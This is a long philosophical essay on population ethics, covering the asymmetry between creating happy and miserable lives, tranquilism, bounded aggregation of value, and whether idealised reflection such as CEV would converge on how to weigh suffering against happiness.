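The asymmetry is harder to hold consistently when it is a claim about which outcomes are better. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child whose lifetime wellbeing is 10, or the same child with a lifetime wellbeing of 50. Nobody else is affected.

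1. A new happy life makes the world neither better nor worse, so having the child at 10 is exactly as good as having no child.
2. For the same reason, having the child at 50 is exactly as good as having no child.
3. Two things that are exactly as good as a third are exactly as good as each other. So having the child at 10 is exactly as good as having her at 50.
4. But having her at 50 is plainly better, because it is better for her and no worse for anyone else.

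Broome uses an argument of this kind to reject neutrality about happy lives. The table lists the main ways to avoid this conclusion, each of which has a drawback.

| Way out | How it ranks the options | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Every happy life adds value | 50, then 10, then no child | Enough lives barely worth living are better than billions of wonderful ones |
| Only lives above some level, such as 30, add value | 50, then no child, then 10 | Adding a tortured person can be better than adding happy people |
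| Outcomes with and without the child aren't precisely comparable | 50 is better than 10, and no child is neither better nor worse than either | Neutral additions can cancel out real harms |
| The ranking depends on what else is possible | 50 is better than 10, and the place of no child can vary | An option that nobody takes can change how the others compare |
| The asymmetry is only about what people have reason to do | 50, then 10, then no child | An outcome can be better though nobody has any reason to bring it about |

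The view that every happy life adds value leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people with 100 units of wellbeing each have a trillion units in total, but two trillion people with 1 unit each, whose lives are barely worth living, have twice as much.

Setting a minimum level of 30 avoids this, because a life then contributes its wellbeing minus 30, so the two trillion lives make the world worse. But one person in torment at −100 contributes −130, while ten mildly happy people at 10 contribute −20 each, or −200 altogether. Adding the person in torment would therefore be better than adding the ten mildly happy people. Gustaf Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion.

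Examples such as Bach and Shakespeare suggest that outcomes may not be precisely comparable. Neither was clearly the greater artist, but they weren't exactly equal either, since a slightly worse Shakespeare wouldn't automatically rank below Bach. If having a child and having no child compare in this way, step 3 fails, because the child at 10 and the child at 50 can both be imprecisely equal to no child without being equal to each other.

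Broome replies that this sort of neutrality is "greedy". Suppose a man's lifetime wellbeing is 80. In outcome A he is alone. In B he is still at 80, and there is also a woman at 10. In C he is at 70 and she is at 50. If adding the woman is neutral, B is no worse than A. C is better than B, since she gains 40 and he loses only 10. So C can't be worse than A. (If it were, B, which is worse than C, would also be worse than A.) Yet C differs from A only in that the man is worse off and the woman has been added, so her supposedly neutral addition has cancelled out the harm to him.

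The same thing could happen on a global scale. Broome expects climate change to kill tens of millions of people and to alter how many people are ever born. If a change in population is neutral in the greedy sense, it could cancel out all those deaths, and climate change would probably be neither good nor bad, which he finds absurd. In *Broome and the intuition of neutrality* (2009), Wlodek Rabinowicz thinks greediness is acceptable. He says the outcomes can't be ranked because it is permissible to prefer either one. This makes neutrality coherent, but it still doesn't let Broome ignore population when judging a policy, as he had wanted to.

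Frick worries instead that if a difference in the number of people is enough to make outcomes hard to compare, adding a miserable person might also be neither better nor worse than adding nobody. That would undermine the more plausible half of the asymmetry. He therefore wants to derive facts about which outcomes are better from our reasons for choosing them. This leads him to deny that an outcome's value depends only on what it contains. Creating a child with a wellbeing of 10 might be no worse than creating no child if those are the only options, but worse if she could have had 50. This fits how people judge parents, but it means nobody can say how good a world is without knowing the alternatives.

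Broome suspects that the intuition is partly about responsibility. A couple may have no duty to have a child, even if doing so would make the world better. Frick doubts that this can explain why they would have no reason at all to have the child. If one outcome is better than another, there must be some reason to choose it, even if other considerations easily outweigh that reason. This objection doesn't affect the weak form, which allows that there is some reason.

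### Can happiness offset suffering within a life?

In practice, even the happiest lives contain some suffering. If the suffering in a possible life is a reason against creating it, and the happiness is no reason in favour, it seems that nobody should ever have children. David Benatar more or less accepts this. He thinks the good things in a possible life can't make up for the bad things in it, so creating a life that contains anything bad is wrong.

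Most people who accept the asymmetry don't want to go that far. They can say, as Frick does, that the standard applies to a whole life. If a life contains 60 units of happiness and 25 of suffering, the happiness helps make the life worth living, just as the air in a climber's tank helps meet her need for oxygen. The happiness can remove the objection to creating the life without giving anyone a reason to create it.

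This is coherent, but it means that happiness can make a life acceptable to create, while any happiness beyond that point adds no reason to create it. It also makes the boundaries between people extremely important. Creating one life with 60 units of happiness and 25 of suffering is acceptable, but creating one life with all the happiness and another with all the suffering is not, because the second person's life isn't worth living and the first person's happiness can't make up for that.

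The answer also depends on how much weight suffering gets. If suffering and happiness count equally, the life with 60 units of happiness and 25 of suffering is worth 35. If suffering counts three times as much, the same life is worth 60 − 75 = −15, so it fails the standard and there is a reason not to create it. If suffering has a lexical threshold, a single hour above that threshold is enough reason not to create an otherwise wonderful life. The asymmetry therefore counts against creating far more lives when suffering gets extra weight than when the two are otherwise weighed equally.

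### Is pleasure good at all?

If pleasure had no positive value, we would not need a special theory about new people. Lukas Gloor (2017), in *Tranquilism*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, defends a view of this kind, on which only cravings make an experience bad. He defines a craving as a consciously felt need to change something about one's current experience. On this view, someone lying comfortably in bed and wanting nothing else is as well off at that moment as someone in ecstasy.

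*Suffering and happiness* (Vinding, 2020) explains how pleasure could be only relief from discomfort. Most people would place the ordinary state between pleasure and pain at zero and pleasure above it, but that ordinary state usually contains some worry, stress or boredom, which we overlook because we are so used to it. If it is really at −3, a pleasure that removes the discomfort only takes us up to 0, and we mistake the relief for something positive. An exciting pleasure might not even reach 0, because excitement often includes wanting more.

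Christoph Fehige applies a similar idea to desires. On his view, antifrustrationism, a frustrated preference is bad, but "we don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences". If someone secretly gave you a pill that made you want to hear a bell, and then rang the bell, you would have one more satisfied preference, but it seems odd to say you would have gained anything. For Fehige, creating a person whose every wish comes true is like giving you the pill and ringing the bell. He thinks that if even one of her wishes is frustrated, it would have been better, considering only her, not to create her.

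Teo Ajantaival calls views of this sort minimalist axiologies (an axiology is a theory of what is good and bad). On these views, one outcome is better than another only if it contains less of something bad, such as suffering, craving or frustration. Minimalists can still value friendship, rest, freedom and pleasure for their effects. Rest prevents burnout, for example, and friends make hardship easier to bear. A new life can likewise be well worth creating because of how much it helps others.

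Minimalists have an easy answer to the problem of the three options. They rank having no child first, then a child at 50, then a child at 10, because both lives contain something bad but the child suffers or craves less at 50. Frick considers a ranking like this but dismisses it, because he can think of no independent reason to place no child above every possible happy life, and he finds it extremely implausible that even the most blissful life would make the world worse. Tranquilism provides such a reason. It also makes the result less implausible, since on this view a life entirely without craving would be exactly as good as no life.

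### Three replies to tranquilism

Pleasure seems good when we pay attention to it. Someone listening to a favourite piece of music notices more than the absence of discomfort. Vinding would say she is mistaking relief for a positive good, and sometimes she may be. But if people can overlook boredom and tension for most of their lives, they can also be wrong when they report that nothing could improve a calm state of mind. Doubts about introspection therefore weaken the evidence for tranquilism as much as the evidence against it.

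It also seems possible to like something without having craved it. Neuroscientists distinguish "wanting" from "liking", and a person who walks past a bakery may enjoy the smell without having missed it a moment earlier. This is a problem for Arthur Schopenhauer, who held that every pleasure satisfies an earlier want. Gloor is in a better position, because he can accept that some pleasures involve no craving and still say that they are no better than contentment. The disagreement is then about whether a blissful person is better off than a calm one when neither wants anything to change. Most people would rather be the blissful one. A tranquilist will answer that they are comparing the two states from outside, and that the calm person feels no lack. That's true, but it doesn't follow that she would gain nothing from bliss.

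One of Vinding's best examples doesn't support the claim that pleasure is worthless. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld imagines a drug that would give people joy as intense as the pain that anaesthetics prevent during surgery. He thinks providing this drug would be less important than providing anaesthetics, and most people would surely agree. But they could agree and still think that happiness has value, with suffering mattering two or ten times as much as equally intense happiness. The example would support tranquilism only if giving the drug to a contented person were no more important than giving her a glass of water she doesn't want.

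People also care about things other than how they feel, such as love, knowledge and achievement. Gloor offers tranquilism only as an account of the value of experiences, so people can combine it with other values. But anyone who does so can no longer conclude from tranquilism alone that creating a happy life adds no value. If love and knowledge are good in themselves, a new person who loves and learns may make the world better even if her pleasures do not.

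A minimalist who rejects all such goods must accept that an empty world would be at least as good as any other. Vinding replies that symmetric views have a worse implication, since they could require killing everyone in agonising ways to replace them with enough happier beings. This is a fair point against anyone who judges actions only by total wellbeing, but it doesn't help show that an empty world would be ideal.

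### MacAskill's case for happy lives

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that creating happy lives is good. He believes that any argument that it is bad to create a life of suffering would also be a good argument that it is good to create a flourishing one. He also imagines happy children he knows of going on to live rewarding lives full of love. It seems to him that the world is at least a little better because they exist, leaving aside their effects on others.

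Vinding thinks the claim about "any argument" is far too strong. One could argue that creating a miserable life is bad because suffering is a problem for the person who has it, while the absence of happiness isn't a problem for anyone if nobody exists to miss it. That argument supports only the claim that creating a miserable life is bad. It may not be convincing, but MacAskill has to respond to it specifically and can't rule it out in advance.

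Vinding also finds the example of the children ambiguous. They already exist, so when we imagine their happiness continuing, we may be thinking how good it is for them to go on living, which supporters of the asymmetry accept. The disagreement is about whether it was good to create them. This is a reasonable criticism, but MacAskill could instead use the example of a button that would create a happy community on a distant planet. Pressing it would make nobody else worse off, and nobody outside the community would ever meet its members. Anyone who would still prefer, even slightly, to press it rejects the strong form of the asymmetry.

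Vinding sees a more serious gap in MacAskill's failure to discuss whether happy lives can outweigh miserable ones. Showing that a new happy life has some value doesn't show that a trillion of them could make up for a life of torture. Someone could press the button for the happy community but refuse if one inhabitant would be in agony. The chapter discusses the Repugnant Conclusion, but that compares wonderful lives with barely good ones and involves no miserable lives.

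MacAskill also considers what to do when unsure which theory of population is right. He reports work by Toby Ord and Hilary Greaves that combines several theories and suggests treating a new life as a benefit if its wellbeing is above some low but positive level. Vinding objects that their analysis leaves out asymmetric views. If someone gives these views substantial weight, the level could rise a great deal, perhaps so far that most new lives no longer count as a benefit to the people who live them. Whether uncertainty favours creating happy lives therefore depends on which theories a person is uncertain between.

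### What each idealising condition would do

Yudkowsky's conditions for extrapolation would affect the asymmetry in different ways.

If people knew more, they could grasp what each possible life would be like as vividly as they now grasp a friend's life. It would be hard to stay indifferent to a happy person they knew that well, though Frick could say that this warmth comes from picturing her as if she already existed. They would also grasp more vividly the misery of people whose lives would go badly. Better knowledge could also settle whether ordinary calm is full of discomfort we don't notice, as tranquilists claim. It wouldn't settle whether bliss is better than a calm with no discomfort at all.

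Clearer thinking would most challenge the strong form as a claim about value, because people would have to decide which part of the three-option problem to give up. It would also help them work out what their intuitions are about. Aaron warns that people may adopt the asymmetry because they misread their own intuitions. For example, someone who thinks that a couple needn't have a child may be responding to the burdens of parenthood or to the couple's right to decide. Neither bears on whether the child's happiness would be good. If this person's neutrality disappears when they consider the button and the distant planet, they never held the strong form. They could still hold the weak form, which avoids the three-option problem by ranking 50 above 10 and 10 above no child.

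Becoming more like the people we wish we were could make us either more or less inclined to value creating happy lives. Many people wish to be more compassionate, and compassion is mainly a response to someone in trouble. Karl Popper, whom Vinding quotes, thought that suffering is a direct appeal for help, and that there is no comparable call to make a contented man happier. A person who could exist but doesn't is even less able to make such an appeal. But others wish to be more generous, or to care about distant generations as much as about their neighbours, and if they became so, they might want those generations to exist.

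The effect of the condition that people grow up farther together is the hardest to predict. Gloor points out that hundreds of millions of people have grown up with Buddhist and similar ideas about desire, and suggests that tranquilism might seem natural to everyone if everyone had. People who spent a very long time talking to one another would all encounter these ideas, but their reactions could depend on what they had heard first. If growing up together includes raising new generations, communities that value new lives would also tend to have more children, many of whom would share their parents' values. The belief that creating happy people is good could therefore spread without an argument persuading anyone, and whoever designed the extrapolation would have to decide whether to correct for that.

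## Can bad things decide the verdict even if goods and bads count equally?

People who reflected might reject every asymmetry discussed so far. They would then have an exchange rate of 1 and no lexical threshold, and they would welcome new happy lives. They could still give priority to preventing suffering because of how they add up value on a large scale.

Most people don't feel that a trillion happy planets would be a thousand times as good as a billion. They may think that value is bounded, so that adding more good or bad only brings it closer to a ceiling or a floor. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, part of the series *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill work out what different kinds of bound imply. If value is bounded in one way that they find fairly natural, a tiny amount of suffering can ruin an enormous and otherwise wonderful future.

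They measure futures on a scale where human extinction is 0 and the best future we could realistically achieve is 1. If a future is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best one, with extinction otherwise, its value is 0.3. They call any future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great". (This method relies on the continuity axiom, so it doesn't cover lexical thresholds.)

One of their examples is a "common-sense utopia" in our solar system, where a hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. On a linear view, value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, so this utopia is worth almost nothing compared with a future that uses all 20 billion galaxies within reach. Even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than the certainty of this utopia. An upper bound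 on value avoids this, since the utopia may already be close to the bound.

### Ten units of good and one of bad

A simple formula shows how a bound works. Let the value of x units of good be

v(x) = x ÷ (x + 1)

One unit of good is worth 0.5, ten are worth about 0.91, and no number is worth as much as 1. Any number of units of bad is worth as much below zero as the same number of units of good is worth above it, so goods and bads count equally.

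Suppose an outcome has g units of good and b units of bad. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the bound, which gives v(g − b), or −v(b − g) if there is more bad than good. Separate aggregation applies the bound to the goods and the bads individually and then subtracts, which gives v(g) − v(b).

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare an outcome that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with an outcome that has 5 units of good and no bad. With the formula above, the two methods rank these outcomes differently:

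| Method | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | v(9) = 0.90 | v(5) = 0.83 | 10 good, 1 bad |
| Separate | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | 0.83 | 5 good, 0 bad |

On the joint view, the unit of bad only cancels the tenth unit of good, which added less than 0.01. On the separate view, it subtracts 0.5, because no earlier unit of bad has reduced its importance.

Someone who aggregates goods and bads separately can therefore behave as if she gave suffering extra weight. When there are 10 units of good and 1 of bad, a little more bad lowers the total about 30 times as much as a little more good raises it. Anyone watching her choices would think she counted bad about 30 times as heavily as good. If there were equal amounts of each, she would trade them one for one.

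The ranking also depends on how high the ceiling is relative to the amounts involved. If the formula were x ÷ (x + 5), so that five units were enough to get halfway to the ceiling, the two outcomes would tie on the separate view. If getting halfway took more than five units, the outcome with 10 units of good would rank higher on both views.

### One star in 10^22

There are about 10^22 stars within reach. Suppose that a civilisation spreads to all of them and uses one part in 10^22 of its resources for bad ends, which amounts to one star system. Let a unit of good be what a common-sense utopia around one star provides, and suppose that this is enough to get halfway to the ceiling. The formula x ÷ (x + 1) already fits, since it values one unit at 0.5. On the separate view:

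1. The civilisation has 10^22 − 1 units of good, which are worth almost exactly 1.
2. It has 1 unit of bad, which takes away 0.5.
3. The total is very slightly below 0.5, so this future isn't mostly great.

The table compares this future with some others. The figures are rounded, and the linear column shows the balance of good over bad divided by 10^22.

| Future | Linear | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
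| Every star good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One star bad, the rest good | 1 | 1 | just under 0.5 |
| Ten stars bad, the rest good | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1% of stars bad, the rest good | 0.98 | 1 | 0 |
| One star good, the rest empty | 10^−22 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the separate view, a universe of utopias with ten bad star systems is much worse than a single happy solar system surrounded by nothing. If 1% of the stars are bad, the future is worth about as much as extinction.

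Besides equal weights and separate aggregation, the result requires a ceiling that applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for one solar system to reach halfway to it. If it took a whole galaxy to get halfway, about one part in 20 billion could go to bad ends before the future stopped being mostly great. The bad star system must also be as bad as a common-sense utopia is good, with a hundred billion people at any one time in misery as intense as the utopians' happiness.

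This makes the result less strange than "one part in 10^22" suggests. Someone who thinks one happy solar system takes us halfway to the best possible future should expect a solar system of misery to be a catastrophe. It is harder to accept that happiness around all the other stars does so little to make up for it.

Symmetric bounds can also give extra weight to happiness. If every star but one were full of misery, the single happy star would raise the total from −1 to about −0.5. Whichever is scarcer counts for more, so separate aggregation with equal weights leads to a focus on suffering only if goods are much more common than bads. MacAskill expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. On a linear view, this is a reason to worry less about bad things, but on the separate view their scarcity makes each of them matter more.

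### Problems with each kind of bound

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't recommend any of these bounded views. They think the most natural bound would apply to the whole universe, including any alien civilisations. But the universe is probably so large that humanity could change its total value only very slightly, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough distance, so such a view is linear in practice. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* similarly argues that theories that don't simply add up everyone's wellbeing can become just as sensitive to population size as theories that do, if there are enough other people in the background.

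Even then, an extra unit of bad needn't count the same as an extra unit of good. If good and bad are bounded separately, and the rest of the universe contains huge amounts of good and half as much bad, the formula used here would count an extra unit of bad four times as much.

A bound on humanity's own contribution avoids near-linearity but can favour a plan that is worse for the universe. Suppose aliens have created either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability. Plan A adds 5 units in either case, so the universe ends up with 5 or 15. Plan B adds 16 units if the aliens created none and nothing if they created 10, so the universe ends up with 16 or 10. Plan B is better for the universe, because its worse result beats plan A's worse result (10 against 5) and its better result beats plan A's better result (16 against 15). Yet if we apply the formula only to what humanity adds, plan A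 scores 0.83 and plan B averages 0.47. This preference for plan A violates what decision theorists call stochastic dominance.

Under joint aggregation, a small change can greatly alter the value of the whole future. If a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of happiness exactly cancel out, the total is 0. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star raises the value to 0.5, halfway to the best possible future, while adding a miserable star system instead lowers it to −0.5. It is hard to believe that one star could make so much difference when the million galaxies of misery are still there.

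In a discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, a commenter proposed avoiding this by multiplying average wellbeing by a bounded function of population size. One more happy star would barely change the average or the size. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a view of this kind, and agreed that it avoids tipping. But the view would still have to apply only to humanity's contribution, and he thought it would probably make near-term extinction look very good. The commenter had suggested treating wellbeing below zero as unbounded, so a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a good one.

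Any limit on how bad things can get also causes problems. On the separate view, a world with 1,000 units of suffering and no happiness is worth about −0.999. Adding a billion more units of suffering would lower this by less than 0.001, while adding one unit of happiness would raise it by 0.5. Creating a billion units of suffering to get one unit of happiness would therefore be an improvement. On the joint view, it would be worth accepting a 50% chance of vastly more suffering for a 50% chance of just enough happiness to cancel the suffering that already exists.

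Removing the floor avoids these conclusions but makes suffering even more decisive. Suppose goods still follow x ÷ (x + 1), while x units of bad count as −x. Goods and bads still count equally in very small amounts, but one bad star system now cancels everything good in the universe, and two outweigh any amount of happiness. MacAskill and Moorhouse think separate aggregation without a meaningful floor is perhaps the least implausible bounded view. If people accepted it on reflection, they would have nearly the same priorities as someone who openly gives suffering extra weight.

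The commenter found separate aggregation implausible because it's unclear what should count as one good or bad thing. It could be a moment, a life or a galaxy. Suppose everyone in the universe is happy 99% of the time and just as intensely miserable the remaining 1%. If we count whole lives, every life is good on balance and the future scores close to 1. If we count moments, 1% of them are bad and the future scores close to 0. I think this is the most serious objection to relying on the one-star result, because the same future can seem almost perfect or almost worthless depending on which unit we count, and equal weighting doesn't settle which one to use.

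### Without a ceiling

Linear views avoid the one-star result because turning one star from good to bad lowers the future's value by only about two parts in 10^22, one for the lost happiness and one for the misery. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think linear views make a mostly great future hard to reach for a different reason. If each region adds value independently, the best future repeats the arrangement of matter that produces the most value per unit of resources. They expect the best arrangements to produce far more than almost all others.

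As weak evidence, they cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. They suspect he was exaggerating, but other kinds of mind might be capable of much more intense experiences than his. If happy humans produced 1% as much value per joule as the best possible minds, a universe full of happy humans would be worth 0.01, even if it contained no suffering. Someone with a linear, symmetric view may therefore worry more about wasted opportunities than about small amounts of suffering.

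MacAskill has since proposed a view with a different kind of bound, developed with Christian Tarsney. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), near-copies of an experience add less and less value, but a new kind of joy can still add a lot. He proposed it partly because he finds a universe full of varied, excellent lives better than one full of copies of the single best life. By default, the theory puts separate but symmetric bounds on good and bad experiences. In a future that already had vast numbers of similar joys, a new kind of torment could therefore count for much more than another familiar joy, but a near-copy of a common torment might hardly count. MacAskill admits that some implications for very bad worlds are "hard to stomach", and in his responses to comments on the paper, he leaves open how the theory should treat negative experiences.

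### Is suffering easier to produce?

Bad outcomes could also deserve priority because they are more likely. A very good human life seems to need many things at once, which may include health, freedom, friendship, interesting things to do and some connection with reality. But constant severe pain can make a life terrible even if all the other conditions are in place. A universe full of suffering insects likewise seems very bad, but a universe full of happy insects doesn't seem nearly as good. Someone can believe this and still weigh equal amounts of good and bad equally, if she thinks happy insects have much less of what makes life good.

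MacAskill and Moorhouse model the complexity of value by multiplying scores between 0 and 1 for different features of a future. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78, but their product is only 0.02 because one score is very low. If there are five features and each score is random, the average product is about 0.03, and only a quarter of futures score above 0.034.

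This model explains why great futures might be rare, but it doesn't show that bad ones are common. It multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, so its lowest possible result is zero, a worthless future. A failed attempt at utopia might produce only machinery, with no minds. To conclude that suffering deserves priority, one has to add that many failures would create minds that suffer.

Suppose a civilisation that doesn't care about wellbeing has a 1% chance of creating vast happiness, a 10% chance of creating equally vast suffering and an 89% chance of creating neither. If the happiness is worth 100 units, the suffering −100 and neither 0, the expected value is 1 − 10 = −9. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would have good reason to prevent this future. The figures are invented, but they illustrate the argument, which changes how much good she expects for each unit of bad without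 changing her values.

The argument is also weaker for anyone who thinks pleasure is the only good, because a mind in simple bliss might be as easy to make as a mind in simple agony, as Shulman assumed. The goods that need many conditions, such as friendship and knowledge, are mostly ones that other theories of wellbeing add to pleasure.

The best reply is that a mature civilisation wouldn't leave the result to chance. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed at flight. People who wanted a good future could aim at it too, even if the target is complicated. If that gave them an 80% chance of vast happiness and a 1% chance of vast suffering, the expected value in the example above would rise to +79.

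But a "mature" civilisation has to be more than rich and technically capable. Farmers raise tens of billions of animals a year in miserable conditions because people want cheap meat, though hardly anyone involved wants the animals to suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. A civilisation that wanted cheap computing could treat artificial minds the same way. The reply works only for a civilisation that cares about everyone it affects, and on the separate view even that civilisation would have to prevent almost every accident.

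### Do popular views already favour avoiding the worst?

Vinding argues in an essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering that ordinary views about population already imply a priority on preventing the worst outcomes. He relies mainly on Caviola and colleagues' finding that when populations are very large, people stop wanting more happy lives but still want fewer miserable ones. The median participant thought 1.5 million was the ideal size for a happy civilisation. Vinding expects the asymmetry to persist, and perhaps grow, at astronomical scales, though he acknowledges that the study didn't test them.

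He compares these answers with philosophical views on which extra happiness adds less and less value, while extra suffering stays just as bad. Thomas Hurka has defended the idea that each additional happy life adds less value. Parfit wrote that "the badness of extra suffering never declines". He took seriously the idea that extra pleasure has diminishing value, but eventually rejected it because of its implications.

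Participants seemed to treat happiness and suffering equally when adding one person but not when comparing large populations. Vinding notes in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* that MacAskill emphasises the first finding. A view of this kind could explain both findings if the first few units of good and bad count equally and only the value of extra good declines.

However, a ceiling can't explain why people preferred one billion happy people to ten billion, because the extra nine billion would add very little but never make things worse. Worries about overcrowding are a more likely explanation, and Vinding accepts that they may have influenced some answers. The researchers also asked about happy and unhappy civilisations separately, so nobody had to choose between creating a huge happy population and preventing a huge unhappy one, which is the choice Vinding's conclusion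 concerns.

Vinding also cites a 2017 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which asked 14,866 people what a future civilisation should strive for. Minimising suffering was the most popular answer, though only about a third of respondents ranked it highest. That is evidence of widespread concern about suffering, but someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally could also choose this answer if she thought suffering was the more urgent problem.

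Reflection might weaken the pattern Vinding describes. When Caviola and colleagues told participants to think hard, their preferences shifted towards larger total happiness. People who could grasp the difference between one billion lives and ten billion might stop treating additional happy lives as unimportant. They would probably care more about enormous unhappy populations too, but they could still end up weighing happiness and suffering more equally than they do now.

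Vinding presents his conclusion as being about what democratic institutions would do if they represented people's views. He doesn't argue that popularity makes those views right. A representative government has to work with the views voters hold today, whereas extrapolation would first correct any trouble voters have with large numbers.

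## Would people who reflect agree, and what happens if they do not?

An AI built on CEV would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Its response to suffering therefore depends on whether idealised people would agree on how to weigh it, and on what happens to the wishes they don't share.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, the essay that follows *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would come to the same view of what makes the future good, even if they had advanced AI to help them think. Nearly everyone wants more health, wealth and freedom, but these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so wanting them reveals little about what people ultimately want.

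Someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally and someone who gives absolute priority to preventing agony both want a cure for cluster headaches. They can work together as long as there are such cures to find. They will disagree once they have to decide whether to fill a galaxy with happy people, knowing that a few of them will be tortured.

Some of today's agreement may also come from pressure to conform. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, when the US government was pressing the Church to give it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

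Past moral progress isn't much more reassuring. Groups that suffered discrimination often won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Animals and people who don't exist yet can't do this, so the process that changed minds about slavery and civil rights may not help settle how to weigh animal suffering or the happiness of possible people.

### How far apart could reflection take people?

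MacAskill and Moorhouse think people's moral views are close now because people have done so little moral reflection. With more reflection, their views could diverge, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but can be far apart after 100 miles.

They suggest a simple model in which every moral view is a point on a plane and reflection is a random walk (strictly, Brownian motion, the continuous version of such a walk). Suppose everyone starts at the same point and takes steps of length 1 in random directions, independently of everyone else.

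1. A random step is as likely to lead back towards the start as away from it. On average, each step adds 1 to the square of a person's distance from the start.
2. After *n* steps the average squared distance is *n*, so the typical distance is √*n*.
3. The gap between two people changes whenever either of them takes a step. It therefore behaves like a single walk of 2*n* steps, and its typical size is √(2*n*).

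After 100 steps, people are typically 10 units from where they began and 14 from each other. After 10,000 steps, the figures are 100 and 141. Disagreement keeps growing in this model, but doubling it takes four times as much reflection.

This result depends heavily on assuming that nothing pulls people towards the same place. Suppose that before each random step, everyone moves a tenth of the way towards some common point, perhaps because they are correcting the same mistakes. The typical gap then eventually levels off at about 3.2 units, even between people who started 1,000 units apart. So the random walk only shows how small differences could grow.

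### What could bring people together?

Correcting factual errors would move people some way towards agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that many moral disagreements are really about facts, and that people make mistakes of reasoning they would admit once someone pointed them out. AI advisers could help with both. They could also simulate billions of reflections for each person, some lasting millions of years, and find arguments that no human would have thought of.

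This would remove the factual part of the dispute, but people would still have to decide how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering.

Everyone tries to escape severe pain, so even people who reject objective moral truth might agree that the states creatures are most driven to escape are bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people value some experiences they would otherwise avoid, such as intense exercise and sad films. That's a fair objection to treating every aversion as a measure of badness, but a sad film is very different from burning to death. This shared psychology gives good reason to expect agreement that torture is terrible, but much less reason to expect agreement on whether a trillion happy lives could outweigh it.

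Some readers of the essay also expected that, after reflection, they would want other people's wishes to be met, which might bring people's values closer together. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this hope to a six-year-old's confidence that he and a classmate will be best friends forever, since both may change enormously.

They are pessimistic partly because they require so much agreement. If value grows in proportion to resources and the best experiences are far better than the rest, two utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are best may each see the other's ideal universe as mostly wasted. Yet both could set the exchange rate between suffering and happiness at 3, so people could agree about the priority of suffering while disagreeing about almost everything else in utopia.

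Rough agreement on the exchange rate between happiness and suffering might not be enough, though, because a small difference can determine whether someone welcomes or regrets a future that contains both.

### One person, several results

Carlsmith's doubts about idealisation suggest that even one person may have no single answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite him to support their claim that a procedure for idealising someone involves many choices. Its designer must decide how to resolve contradictions, how much to trust intuitions compared with simple theories, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far the person may move from her present values.

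Suppose that a woman believes three things:

- No number of happy years can make up for an hour of the worst agony.
- Each step in the sequence from one person's agony to many people's pinpricks makes things worse.
- Enough happy years can make up for any number of pinpricks.

She can't hold all three claims without contradiction. Under a procedure that gives most weight to her strongest judgements about particular cases, she might drop the claim about the sequence and accept a lexical threshold. Under one that favours simple principles, she might drop the claim about agony and accept a finite exchange rate. Either change would remove the contradiction, and she could know every fact and still not know which to choose.

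She could ask which procedure her idealised self would prefer, but she would already need a procedure to find out. An objectively correct procedure would solve the problem, but people often accept idealising subjectivism because they doubt that objective standards exist, so it would be odd for them to rely on such a standard here.

If there is an objective moral truth, idealised people might all discover it. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that this truth could seem so alien that many people wouldn't want to act on it, or would choose not to learn it. This is a bigger problem for a society than for an AI built on CEV, which could act on what people would want without first persuading them. But people might reasonably object to an AI that remade the world according to values they found repellent.

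### What do people say about their own reflection?

There is little direct testimony about how reflection affects people's views on suffering. Gloor, who is sympathetic to suffering-focused views, wrote that after grappling with the arguments in population ethics, more people seem to become upside-focused (in practice putting most weight on securing very good futures), or at least strongly opposed to extinction. He had little reason to exaggerate an impression that counts against his own side, but he gave no figures.

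It also does not show that these people came to weigh happiness and suffering equally. Some may still give suffering extra weight but expect the future to contain far more happiness than suffering. Others may oppose extinction out of respect for the plans of people already alive.

In the 2017 online discussion of risks of astronomical suffering, Christiano said that suffering-focused ethics seemed connected with distrust of philosophical deliberation. A participant replied that Tomasik and others at the Foundational Research Institute didn't seem particularly averse to such deliberation. Christiano explained that people differ over which changes in their values they would endorse and which they would regard as drift. He thought Tomasik was unusually inclined to call a change drift. He had encountered similar views one other time and had heard that they were fairly common in that group, but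 he said he might be mistaken.

The participant also offered a strategic explanation. People who give priority to preventing suffering have an incentive to make others take a position now, before the important decisions are made. People who think the badness of bad futures doesn't greatly outweigh the goodness of good ones have an incentive to recommend caution and more reflection. If so, enthusiasm for deliberation may partly reflect what people hope to gain from it.

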